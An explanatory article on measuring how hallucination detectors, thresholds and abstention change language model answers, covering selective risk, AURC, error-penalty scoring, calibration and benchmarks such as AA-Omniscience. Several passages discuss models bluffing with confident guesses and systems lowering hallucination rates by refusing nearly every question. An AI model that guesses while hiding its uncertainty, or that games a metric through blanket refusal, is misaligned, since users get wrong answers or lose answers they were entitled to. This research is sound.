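# Measuring what abstention and verification do to language model answers

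## What does it mean to measure a detector's effect end to end?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some of what they write is false but reads as fluently as the rest. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. One way to deal with them is to add a *detector*, a component that scores how likely an answer, a claim or a single token is to be wrong. The score alone doesn't change what the reader sees. The system also needs a *threshold*, the score above which it acts, and an *intervention*, the action it takes, such as withholding the answer, verifying it, revising it or stopping the text partway.

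Most research on detectors reports how well their scores separate wrong answers from correct ones. People who read the answers care about how many correct and wrong ones they receive and how long they wait. An end-to-end measurement therefore treats the model, detector, threshold and intervention as one system. The evaluator runs the same questions with and without the intervention and compares the results, counting both the errors removed and the correct answers lost.

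### One question, from draft to grade

Language models without search tools still get simple questions about obscure facts wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of asking which US television station first showed *To Serve and Protect*, a Canadian reality series.

Suppose the model drafts the name of a station. The detector scores the draft 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is above the operator's threshold of 0.5, so the detector fires. The intervention in this system is abstention, which means the system discards the draft and replies "I don't know" instead. A grader then compares this reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

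SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, uses those three marks. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) ran a system of this kind on SimpleQA in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They attached a detector to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model that Meta released in December 2024, and the system abstained as soon as any token scored above the threshold. The detector worked while the model was still writing, which matters much more for a long answer than for a one-line answer.

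An "I don't know" about the television station may have replaced a wrong draft or a correct one, and the grader marks it as not attempted either way. To tell the two cases apart, the evaluator has to grade the draft too. Replacing a correct draft is a *false alarm*, and letting a wrong draft through because its score stayed under the threshold is a *miss*. The grader is often another language model. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to label each response as correct, hallucinated or an abstention.

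### Where the score comes from

The detectors that need the least compute use token probabilities. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The detector flags an answer if the chosen tokens had low probability (high perplexity) or if probability was spread widely over the alternatives (high entropy). It can wrongly flag a correct answer, because probability can also spread over several wordings of that answer.

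Semantic entropy avoids this problem by sampling. The system asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of probability in each group. Five samples that all name one station give an entropy of 0. If three name one station and the other two each name a different one, the entropy is about 0.95 with natural logarithms, and the draft looks more doubtful. The method requires several generations per question, and it misses errors that the model repeats every time, because identical wrong answers also score 0.

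In self-evaluation, the system shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and takes the probability of "False" as the score. A related method asks, before the model has answered, whether it knows the answer. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, credit Kadavath and colleagues with distinguishing P(True), the probability that a given answer is right, from P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer.

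A probe is a small classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing each token. A linear probe's score is σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *h* is the vector of activations at one layer, *w* and *b* are weights the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A probe adds almost no delay, but it needs labelled training data and access to the model's internals, which an outside user of a commercial model usually lacks. For their strongest probes, Obeso and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights inside the model.

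Detectors that use more computation do not reliably score better. On mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025, Yang and colleagues compared several detectors by macro F1, which here measures how well a yes-or-no verdict matches whether the model can solve the problem (1 is perfect). The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, agreement among five answers scored 0.78, and semantic entropy over five answers scored 0.75. Across 17 datasets, Li and colleagues similarly found that access to a model's internals raises the best attainable result but does not guarantee a gain, and that a detector's success depends on the task and the model.

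### A hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. The *base rate*, the share of wrong answers before any intervention, is 40%. A detector flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones, and the system withholds every flagged answer.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Withheld | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| Reaching the reader | 54 | 12 | 66 |

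Three ratios describe the detector:

- *Recall* is the share of wrong answers on which it fires: 28 of 40, or 70%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of correct answers on which it fires: 6 of 60, or 10%.
- *Precision* is the share of its warnings that are right: 28 of 34, or 82%.

Two more measures describe the system. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, here 66%. *Selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Here it is 12 of 66, or 18%, down from 40%. The number of correct answers also falls, from 60 to 54.

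With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, the same arithmetic works for any such system:

coverage = 1 − *br* − (1 − *b*)*f*

selective risk = *b*(1 − *r*) / coverage

Selective risk on its own is easy to game. As Yona and colleagues point out, a model can trivially reach zero hallucinations by refusing every question it is not certain about. Coverage and the number of correct answers both reveal this. Whether 28 fewer errors are worth losing six correct answers depends on the error penalty, which is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the value of a correct one.

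The 60–40 split is invented to give round numbers, but the detector's performance is roughly realistic. The best probes of Obeso and colleagues detected about 70% of fabricated names, dates and citations in long texts at a false positive rate of 10%. On short trivia questions, recall at the same false positive rate reached 95% with Llama-3.3-70B, but the probes did much worse on other short questions.

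### Where coverage and selective risk come from

Both measures are older than language models. In 1957 Chow, working on machines that read printed characters, let the machine reject a character instead of guessing, and put separate weights on errors, rejections and correct readings. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate, and an optimum rejection rule, which is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely label is below a threshold. If the probabilities are right, no other rule rejects fewer cases at the same error rate.

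That condition is often hard to meet for free text. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging Data to Say No* that a system often cannot get calibrated probabilities (ones that match the actual frequency of correct outputs) when the set of possible outputs is unbounded, as it is for image captions. Researchers therefore use a variety of substitute scores.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term "selective classification" for Chow's reject option and studied the trade-off between risk and coverage. Their selective classifier pairs a function *f*, which gives the answer, with a function *g*, which is 1 where the system answers and 0 where it abstains. Coverage is the average of *g*. Selective risk is the average of loss times *g*, divided by coverage, or 0.12 / 0.66 in the example. They also proved that, for linear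 classifiers and some data distributions, the system can guarantee zero errors only by abstaining on every input.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, carried the approach over to deep networks. Their method uses a labelled sample to choose a threshold that keeps selective risk under a chosen target with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it guaranteed 2% error with 99.9% probability while the network still classified almost 60% of the images. (An image counted as correct if the true label was among the network's top five guesses.)

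The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the sample, but users' questions often don't. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested this situation in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT, a small language model by today's standards, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then drew half the test questions from other sources. The model's probabilities were too high for its answers to the unfamiliar half. When the answers given had to be 80% accurate, the model could answer 48% of the questions if those probabilities determined when it abstained. Using a separate classifier instead raised this to 56%. The classifier had been trained to predict the model's errors, partly on questions from an unfamiliar source that wasn't in the test. A perfect ranking of the same model's answers would have raised coverage to 75%.

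### What AUC leaves open

Papers on detectors usually lead with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC. To draw the curve, an evaluator lowers the threshold step by step and plots recall against the false positive rate at each step. The area under it has a convenient meaning: the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example there are 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, so an AUC of 0.90 would mean that the wrong one has the higher score in 2,160 of them. (Kamath and colleagues use "AUC" for a different area, the one under the curve of risk against coverage, where lower is better.)

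AUC does not depend on a threshold and reacts little to the base rate. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) uses it as the main measure for those reasons, since the five models it tests hallucinated on 44% to 77% of the questions. AUC is a sensible way to rank detectors, but it is not enough to predict what a reader gets. The arithmetic above requires a recall and a false positive rate at one threshold, a base rate and an intervention, and AUC specifies none of them.

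Two detectors with the same AUC can perform differently at the threshold a system uses. On long factual texts from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.712 for token entropy and 0.714 for semantic entropy. At a false positive rate of 10%, token entropy caught 30% of the fabricated items and semantic entropy caught 39%. In the 100-answer example, those recalls give selective risks of 34% and 31%. On mathematics problems, their LoRA probe had a slightly higher AUC than the linear probe (0.875 against 0.864) but a lower recall at the same false positive rate (65% against 69%).

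A stricter threshold also discards more correct answers than most readers would infer from an AUC. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with a base rate of 25% and a detector with an AUC of 0.71. Reducing selective risk to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. With an AUC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only from 0.95 upwards. They put the published AUC range for realistic factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. The LoRA probe of Obeso and colleagues is well above that on TriviaQA, at 0.98 for Llama-3.3-70B, though TriviaQA asks about better-known facts. But that AUC was a poor guide to how the team's abstaining system behaved on SimpleQA, where reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

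Withholding more also doesn't always make the remainder more reliable. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) reports a test on clinical summaries in which the system withheld the passages with the weakest support in the source. With HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, withholding a fifth of the passages raised the faithful share of the rest from 61.7% to 72.6%. For every 100 passages, this removed about 16 unfaithful ones and 4 faithful ones. But with Qwen3-8B, a general model, the faithful share was lower than with nothing withheld once the system kept fewer than 20% of the passages.

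The base rate matters just as much. Here is the detector from the example, with its 70% recall and 10% false positive rate, on three different models:

| Wrong drafts per 100 | Wrong / correct withheld | Wrong / correct reaching the reader | Precision | Coverage | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7 / 9 | 3 / 81 | 44% | 84% | 4% |
| 40 | 28 / 6 | 12 / 54 | 82% | 66% | 18% |
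| 94 | 66 / 1 | 28 / 5 | 99% | 34% | 84% |

With the best of the three models, the system throws away more correct answers than wrong ones. With the worst, nearly all the answers it flags are wrong, but so are most of the answers it lets through. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), an audit of detectors on small models that run on a user's own device, includes a case like the one in the bottom row. Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from 2024, answered 6% of 200 trivia questions correctly. A simple detector based on word overlap between repeated answers reached a respectable AUC of 0.836 on it, though that figure rests on only 12 correct answers. Even a flawless detector would leave the reader with 12 answers to 200 questions.

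Changing the intervention can change the results even when the detector, its threshold and its AUC stay the same. Suppose the system sends the 34 flagged answers from the original example to a search-based check instead of withholding them. The check confirms all six correct answers, repairs 14 of the 28 wrong ones and lets the other 14 through; these rates are invented. The reader now gets 74 correct answers and 26 wrong ones, compared with 54 and 12 when the system withheld flagged answers. Coverage rises from 66% to 100%, selective risk rises from 18% to 26%, and 34 of the answers arrive later.

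## How should correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions be scored?

An evaluator needs a scoring rule to choose between a system that gives 54 correct answers and 12 wrong ones and a system that gives 74 correct answers and 26 wrong ones. Any rule that combines correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions into one number assigns a value to abstention, even if the evaluator didn't intend it to.

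*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% right.

| Score | An abstention counts as | Model answering 5% | Model answering 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (correct / all questions) | a wrong answer | 4.95% | 72% |
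| Hallucination rate (wrong / all questions) | a correct answer | 0.05% | 8% |
| Accuracy minus hallucination rate | halfway between the two | 4.9 points | 64 points |
| Accuracy on answered questions only | nothing at all | 99% | 90% |

The 80% model has higher accuracy and the 5% model has a lower hallucination rate, but neither score shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain. The 80% model might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. It could even halve its hallucination rate without any judgement, by discarding half of its answers at random.

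The error penalty λ makes the value of an abstention explicit:

score = (correct − λ × wrong) / all questions

With λ = 0 this is accuracy, and with λ = 1 it is accuracy minus hallucination rate. If a wrong answer is worth 0 and a correct one 1, an abstention is worth λ / (1 + λ). That is 0 for λ = 0, one half for λ = 1, and close to 1 when λ is very large. In the example, the 5% model is the better choice only if λ is above about 8.4, meaning that a wrong answer does more than eight times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

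### The risk-coverage curve

Instead of a single score, an evaluator can report coverage and selective risk separately. If a system has an adjustable threshold, the evaluator can compute both at every setting and plot the results as a *risk-coverage curve*. Here are ten invented answers, ordered from most to least confident. Each row shows the result if the system gives that answer and all those above it, and withholds the rest.

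| Coverage | Last answer added | Wrong so far | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | correct | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | correct | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | correct | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | wrong | 1 | 25% |
| 50% | correct | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | correct | 1 | 17% |
| 70% | wrong | 2 | 29% |
| 80% | correct | 2 | 25% |
| 90% | wrong | 3 | 33% |
| 100% | wrong | 4 | 40% |

An operator who has to answer a certain share of questions needs the *risk at fixed coverage*, which is 25% at 80% coverage. If the limit is instead on the share of given answers that may be wrong, the operator needs the *coverage at fixed risk*. With a limit of 20%, the system can answer 60% of the questions. The curve doesn't rise steadily, so a small change in the threshold can raise or lower the risk, especially with so few answers.

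Coverage at fixed risk looks too good if the evaluator picks the threshold on the same answers that produce the reported result. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, avoids this by setting the threshold with Geifman and El-Yaniv's guaranteed-risk method and then checking on separate data that the risk stays within the target.

To compare whole curves, researchers often use the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), where lower is better. For a finite set of answers, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it as the average of the selective risks at each step. The ten risks in the table average 0.189. If the confidence scores ranked the answers at random, the expected risk would be 40% at every coverage, and the expected AURC would be 0.400. A perfect ranking, with all four errors at the bottom,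 would give 0.113.

So even perfect confidence scores can't bring AURC to zero if the model makes mistakes. An AURC of 0.189 is good for a model that is wrong 40% of the time but very poor for one that is wrong 10% of the time. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) reports this criticism from Vazhentsev and colleagues, who suggest rescaling AURC so that a perfect order scores 0 and a random one scores 1. On this scale, the ten answers above score 0.26.

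### Matched coverage

AURC only works for systems with an adjustable threshold. In selective answering, the threshold is outside the model and the operator can change it. Abstention training builds the decision whether to answer into the model, which then has one fixed coverage and is only a single point on the risk-coverage plot.

Zhang and colleagues compare the two at *matched coverage*. They set the selective system's threshold so that it answers the same share of questions as the trained model, then compare the risks. Suppose a trained model answers seven of the ten questions and gets one wrong, a risk of 14%. The selective system in the table has a risk of 29% at 70% coverage, so the trained model does better. Comparing the trained model with the same selective system at 30% coverage, where the risk is zero, would have led to the opposite conclusion.

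If a trained model is more accurate at matched coverage, it may have become better at withholding wrong answers, or it may know more of the answers. The comparison doesn't show which. The result also applies only to the coverage at which the evaluator compared the models, because their curves of accuracy against coverage can cross.

### Is AURC a good summary?

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC punishes confident errors far too heavily. An invented example shows the effect. Two detectors rank the same ten answers, four of which are wrong:

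| | Confidence ranks of the four errors | AUC | AURC | AUGRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector A | 1, 8, 9, 10 | 0.75 | 0.358 | 0.16 |
| Detector B | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.50 | 0.307 | 0.22 |

Detector A makes one bad mistake and otherwise ranks the answers perfectly. Detector B, with an AUC of 0.50, does no better than chance, yet it has the better (lower) AURC. A wrong answer ranked first raises the selective risk at every coverage, most of all when the system has given only one or two answers. With ten answers, an error in first place adds 0.293 to AURC, about 29 times the 0.010 added by an error in last place.

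Traub and colleagues accept selective risk at one fixed threshold, because a patient whose scan the system has classified wants to know how often such results are wrong. They object to averaging it over all thresholds, because it ignores the rejected cases and so describes a different group of cases at each threshold. They replace it with *generalized risk*, which divides the number of wrong answers given by the number of all questions instead of the number answered. Its average over all coverages is the *area under the generalized risk coverage curve* (AUGRC), which they interpret as the average risk of an undetected failure. Under AUGRC, an error in first place counts ten times as much as one in last place, and A beats B. When they compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six classification datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the rankings on five.

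Generalized risk at a single threshold is the same quantity as the hallucination rate in the first table, so refusing questions lowers it too. AUGRC avoids this problem because it averages generalized risk over the same range of coverage for every detector.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, and AURC remains in common use. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) studies how to estimate it from finite samples. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) derives the uneven weighting from AURC's definition. Each error has a weight of −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of answers with lower confidence, so the weight grows without limit towards the most confident answer. The paper compares this weighting to that of inverse focal loss, a function for training models.

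Whether the heavy weight is a flaw depends on how selective the system will be. If it answers only three of the ten questions, B is better because it makes no errors and A makes one. If it answers seven, A is better, with one error to B's four. An operator who knows roughly what coverage or risk is acceptable will learn more from that part of the curve than from either area.

### Do benchmarks reward guessing?

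Most tests that developers use to compare language models report plain accuracy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a main reason why models still hallucinate after developers trained them not to. Accuracy gives one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else, so a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. The best strategy is therefore to guess, however small *p* is.

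"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, was asked for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model that guesses birthdays at random for 3,650 strangers will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and its accuracy will be higher than if it had abstained every time.

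Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine mark each response as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, and its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help much. A model that never bluffs would do well on those tests, but on nearly all other benchmarks it would score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses when unsure.

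They propose to change the existing benchmarks by putting the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. The penalty is 1 for *t* = 0.5 and 9 for *t* = 0.9. For *t* = 0.75 it is 3, although the paper prints 2. This is the error penalty λ again, and *t* equals λ / (1 + λ), the value of an abstention on the scale from 0 to 1.

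Some school and university entrance exams, including India's JEE, already work this way. Some tests for language models also penalize wrong answers, but few state the penalty to the model. Kalai and colleagues think stating it matters because developers will never agree on the right penalty if it stays hidden. The choice of a hidden penalty determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores best. If the penalty is stated, a single model can adapt to it and do best at every *t*. An evaluator can also ask the same questions at several values of *t* and check whether the model's accuracy and error rates change accordingly.

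The proposal has met some difficulties:

- *The model may not know its chances.* As Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, put it, such a rule gives an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that the model knows how likely it is to be right. They scored Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, under stated thresholds. Their score equals coverage × (1 − selective risk − *t*), so it is negative whenever the given answers are correct less often than *t*. On one of their two question sets, even a separately trained answer selector scored below a system that refuses every question.
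- *The model may not adjust.* Zhang and colleagues note that it is hard to make an abstention-trained model answer more or less often by prompting it. Training with different rewards doesn't reliably help, since such models tend to settle into a narrow, cautious range of answer rates.
- *Three outcomes are too few.* Kalai and colleagues concede that correct, wrong and "I don't know" leave out the size of an error. They also leave out the option of hedging or dropping a doubtful detail. A biography with one false statement would count the same as one with ten.
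- *The penalty is somewhat arbitrary.* The ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but as Kalai and colleagues point out, harm varies with the application and the user. A good score at *t* = 0.75 doesn't mean that a model suits a use where mistakes cost much more.

The claim about causes is also less certain than the arithmetic. When answers are scored by accuracy alone, guessing gives a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues support their larger claim with theory and a survey of benchmarks, but only a change of scoring could test their prediction that models would hallucinate less if the main leaderboards scored differently.

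### How current models do when wrong answers cost points

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a widely reported test from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, already subtracts points for errors. It has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities, which models answer without search tools. Models are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but they aren't told the penalty, so the test only partly follows the proposal by Kalai and colleagues.

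A grading model puts each response into one of four categories. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, the response "24.8" is correct and "28.0" is incorrect. "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and a response that admits to not knowing is not attempted. With *c*, *i*, *p* and *a* for the numbers of correct, incorrect, partially correct and not attempted responses, the main measures are:

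net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score, which the 2025 paper calls the Omniscience Index, uses an error penalty of 1. The hallucination rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. It differs from the hallucination rate in the first table, which divides wrong answers by all questions, and from selective risk, which divides them by the answers given.

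This makes the rate easy to misread. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, while Claude 4.1 Opus's published accuracy of 36% and net score of 4.8 imply a rate of about 49%. Haiku was better at holding back when it didn't know, but the answers it did give were more likely to be wrong. It got only 16% of the questions right, and 26% of the remaining 84% is about 22% of all questions. Leaving partial answers aside, about 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 46% for Opus.

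A model that can answer few questions correctly can also achieve a very low hallucination rate by abstaining often. In a later Artificial Analysis ranking on the original questions, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Given its size, it presumably declined to answer nearly every question.

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 in its high setting had one of the highest accuracies, at 39%, but its hallucination rate of 81% means that it got about 49% of the questions wrong.

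The best models now do far better. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a new version of the test, which has 3,000 questions and whose scores are not directly comparable with the old ones, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, which lowered most models' scores, so an easier test can't explain the improvement.

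These are the leaders on each measure, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon (High), 54 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (Xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (Xhigh), 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon (High), 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon (High), 11% | Command A+, 14% |

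The words in brackets are settings, mostly for how much computation the model may use. A different model leads on each measure, as in Zhang and colleagues' example.

The published figures imply that, out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 in its Max setting answered roughly 68 correctly and 22 wrongly, while Carbon answered about 59 correctly and 5 wrongly. Leaving partial answers aside again, 24% of Fable's answers were wrong and 7% of Carbon's. Carbon's lead depends on the penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. With a penalty of about one half, which Jackson and colleagues suggest as a possible change, the two would be roughly level, and with no penalty Fable would lead by nine points. Argon, with a rate of 4%, also answered fewer questions correctly than Fable. Its net score is not among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly.

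The table has one point for each setting of a model, so it doesn't compare models at matched coverage. For example, it can't show how Fable would have done if it had answered as few questions as Carbon. It also provides no evidence about models with access to a search engine.

In the Intelligence Index, the company's overall ranking of models, accuracy counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. With these weights, a model can become more useful without making any new mistakes and still gain nothing. If a model with Fable's results correctly answers one more question in 100 that it used to decline, its accuracy rises from 68% to 69%, which adds 0.10 points to the Index. But the number of questions it doesn't answer correctly falls from 32 to 31, and 22 of them are still wrong answers. Its hallucination rate therefore rises from 69% to 71%, which takes off 0.11 points.

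## What does a false alarm cost, and where should the threshold be set?

A system that withholds a flagged answer either spares the reader an error or takes away a correct answer. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, then withholding a wrong answer raises the score by λ, while a false alarm, which withholds a correct answer, lowers it by 1.

### When withholding pays

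With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, the system withholds a wrong draft on a share *br* of all questions and a correct draft on a share (1 − *b*)*f*. Adding the detector therefore raises the average score if

λ × *br* > (1 − *b*)*f*

or, put differently, if λ is above the break-even value

break-even λ = (1 − *b*)*f* / (*br*)

In the 100-answer example, this is 6 / 28, or about 0.21. The operator only needs to know whether a wrong answer does at least about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good. If it does, withholding beats answering everything. With λ = 1, withholding raises the score per 100 questions from 20 points (60 − 40) to 42 (54 − 12). With λ = 0.1, it lowers the score from 56 to about 53.

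This test only compares one threshold with having no detector, so a threshold can pass it and still be a poor choice. Suppose a lower threshold makes the same detector flag 90% of the wrong answers and 30% of the correct ones. The system now withholds 36 wrong answers and 18 correct ones, so break-even λ is 0.5. With λ = 1, the score is 38, which is higher than the 20 without a detector but lower than the 42 at the original threshold. The lower threshold withholds 8 more wrong answers and 12 more correct ones than the original, which raises the score only if λ is above 1.5.

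### The same detector on a better model

As the earlier comparison of three models showed, if the model is wrong only 10% of the time, the same detector withholds more correct answers than wrong ones (9 against 7 per 100). Precision falls from 82% to 44%, and break-even λ rises to about 1.3. With λ = 1, the detector lowers this model's score from 80 to 78, although it more than doubled the weaker model's score.

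The reason is easiest to see in odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *r* / *f*

Only the last factor, 70% / 10% = 7, depends on the detector. An alarm multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by seven, so most alarms are correct if the odds start at 40 to 60, but most are false if they start at 10 to 90.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Precision | Break-even λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
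| 40% | 82% | 0.21 |
| 10% | 44% | 1.3 |
| 2% | 12.5% | 7 |

To keep precision at 82% when 10% of drafts are wrong, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to 1.7% with no loss of recall. The detector can still be worth using if the penalty for a wrong answer is high. For example, if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, withholding flagged answers is better than giving them even in the bottom row, where seven of eight alarms are false.

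The table assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when the model changes, but they may not. If the new model mainly stops making the errors that were easy to detect, recall on the remaining errors falls and break-even λ rises further. So an operator who upgrades the model should measure the detector's recall and false positive rate again.

### Chow's rule

If the detector gives a probability instead of an arbitrary score, the best threshold follows directly from λ. As with a penalty stated in the question, giving an answer that has probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, so the system should answer only if

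*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

This is Chow's 1970 rejection rule, written in terms of λ. A detector that scores the probability of an *error* should fire above 1 / (1 + λ). The base rate doesn't appear in the rule because *p* already includes it. Drafts from a better model have a higher *p*, so fewer of them fall below the threshold for *p*.

Models that abstain on their own have an implicit threshold too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated it for GPT-4o (2024), which abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%. Under Chow's rule, this would correspond to a λ of about 3.3. But the change from abstaining to answering was gradual, since a 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstention by only about 12 points.

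### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

Chow's rule works only if answers with *p* = 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. A detector can rank answers well and still fail this requirement, as Terven and colleagues found with Qwen3-14B. They used self-evaluation, with P(True) as *p*. One filter used this raw probability. Another first corrected it with a two-parameter logistic function fitted to 500 labelled answers. The correction doesn't change the order of the answers, so both filters have the same AUC, 0.779. But the decisions differed greatly at the two thresholds they tested, 65% and 85%:

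| TriviaQA, both thresholds combined | Coverage | Selective risk | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw probability | 71% | 36% | −0.075 |
| Calibrated probability | 20% | 23% | +0.024 |
| Refusing every question | 0% | none | 0 |

For a threshold *t*, a correct answer earned 1 − *t* points and a wrong one lost *t*. The raw filter was so overconfident that refusing every question would have scored better. The calibrated filter scored only slightly better than refusing every question, and nearly all of its gain came from the 65% threshold. At 85%, it answered only two of 2,000 questions.

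Calibration also doesn't carry over reliably to other questions. Terven and colleagues applied the correction fitted on TriviaQA to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. At the 65% threshold, every answer given had an estimated probability above 65%, but only 37% were right. Part of this gap comes from strict grading, which required an exact match with a reference answer. A review of 75 NQ-Open responses found 19 wrongly marked as errors.

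### Scoring the decisions

Good calibration is not enough either. If a model is right half the time, a detector that assigns 0.5 to every answer is perfectly calibrated but useless, because no threshold separates the correct answers from the wrong ones. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, use this case to criticize expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The useless detector has an error of 0, the same as a perfect one. A detector that assigns 0.75 to every correct answer and 0.25 to every wrong one has an error of 0.25, even though any threshold between those values separates correct answers from wrong ones perfectly.

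Their alternative measure is called EURO, for "expected utility renormalized by the oracle". The evaluator chooses a penalty, applies Chow's rule with *t* = λ / (1 + λ), and gives credit for correct answers given and wrong answers withheld:

EURO = [(1 − *t*) × correct given + *t* × wrong withheld] / [(1 − *t*) × all correct drafts + *t* × all wrong drafts]

A perfect detector scores 1, and one that gets every decision wrong scores 0. With λ = 1, the decisions in the 100-answer example score (54 + 28) / 100 = 0.82, compared with 0.60 if the system gives every answer. AUC-EURO is the average of this score over all values of *t* from 0 to 1.

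The ACUTE protocol builds a detector by training a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. Subramani and colleagues tested it on six open models from 2024 and 2025 with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each cell below gives the calibration error (lower is better), then the AUC-EURO (higher is better).

| Task | Token probability | Recalibrated token probability | Best ACUTE variant |
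| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 0.17 / 0.72 | 0.07 / 0.79 | 0.07 / 0.83 |
| Calls to software tools (APIGen) | 0.22 / 0.53 | 0.02 / 0.78 | 0.06 / 0.88 |
| Summaries of papers (SciTLDR) | 0.15 / 0.66 | 0.08 / 0.77 | 0.08 / 0.78 |

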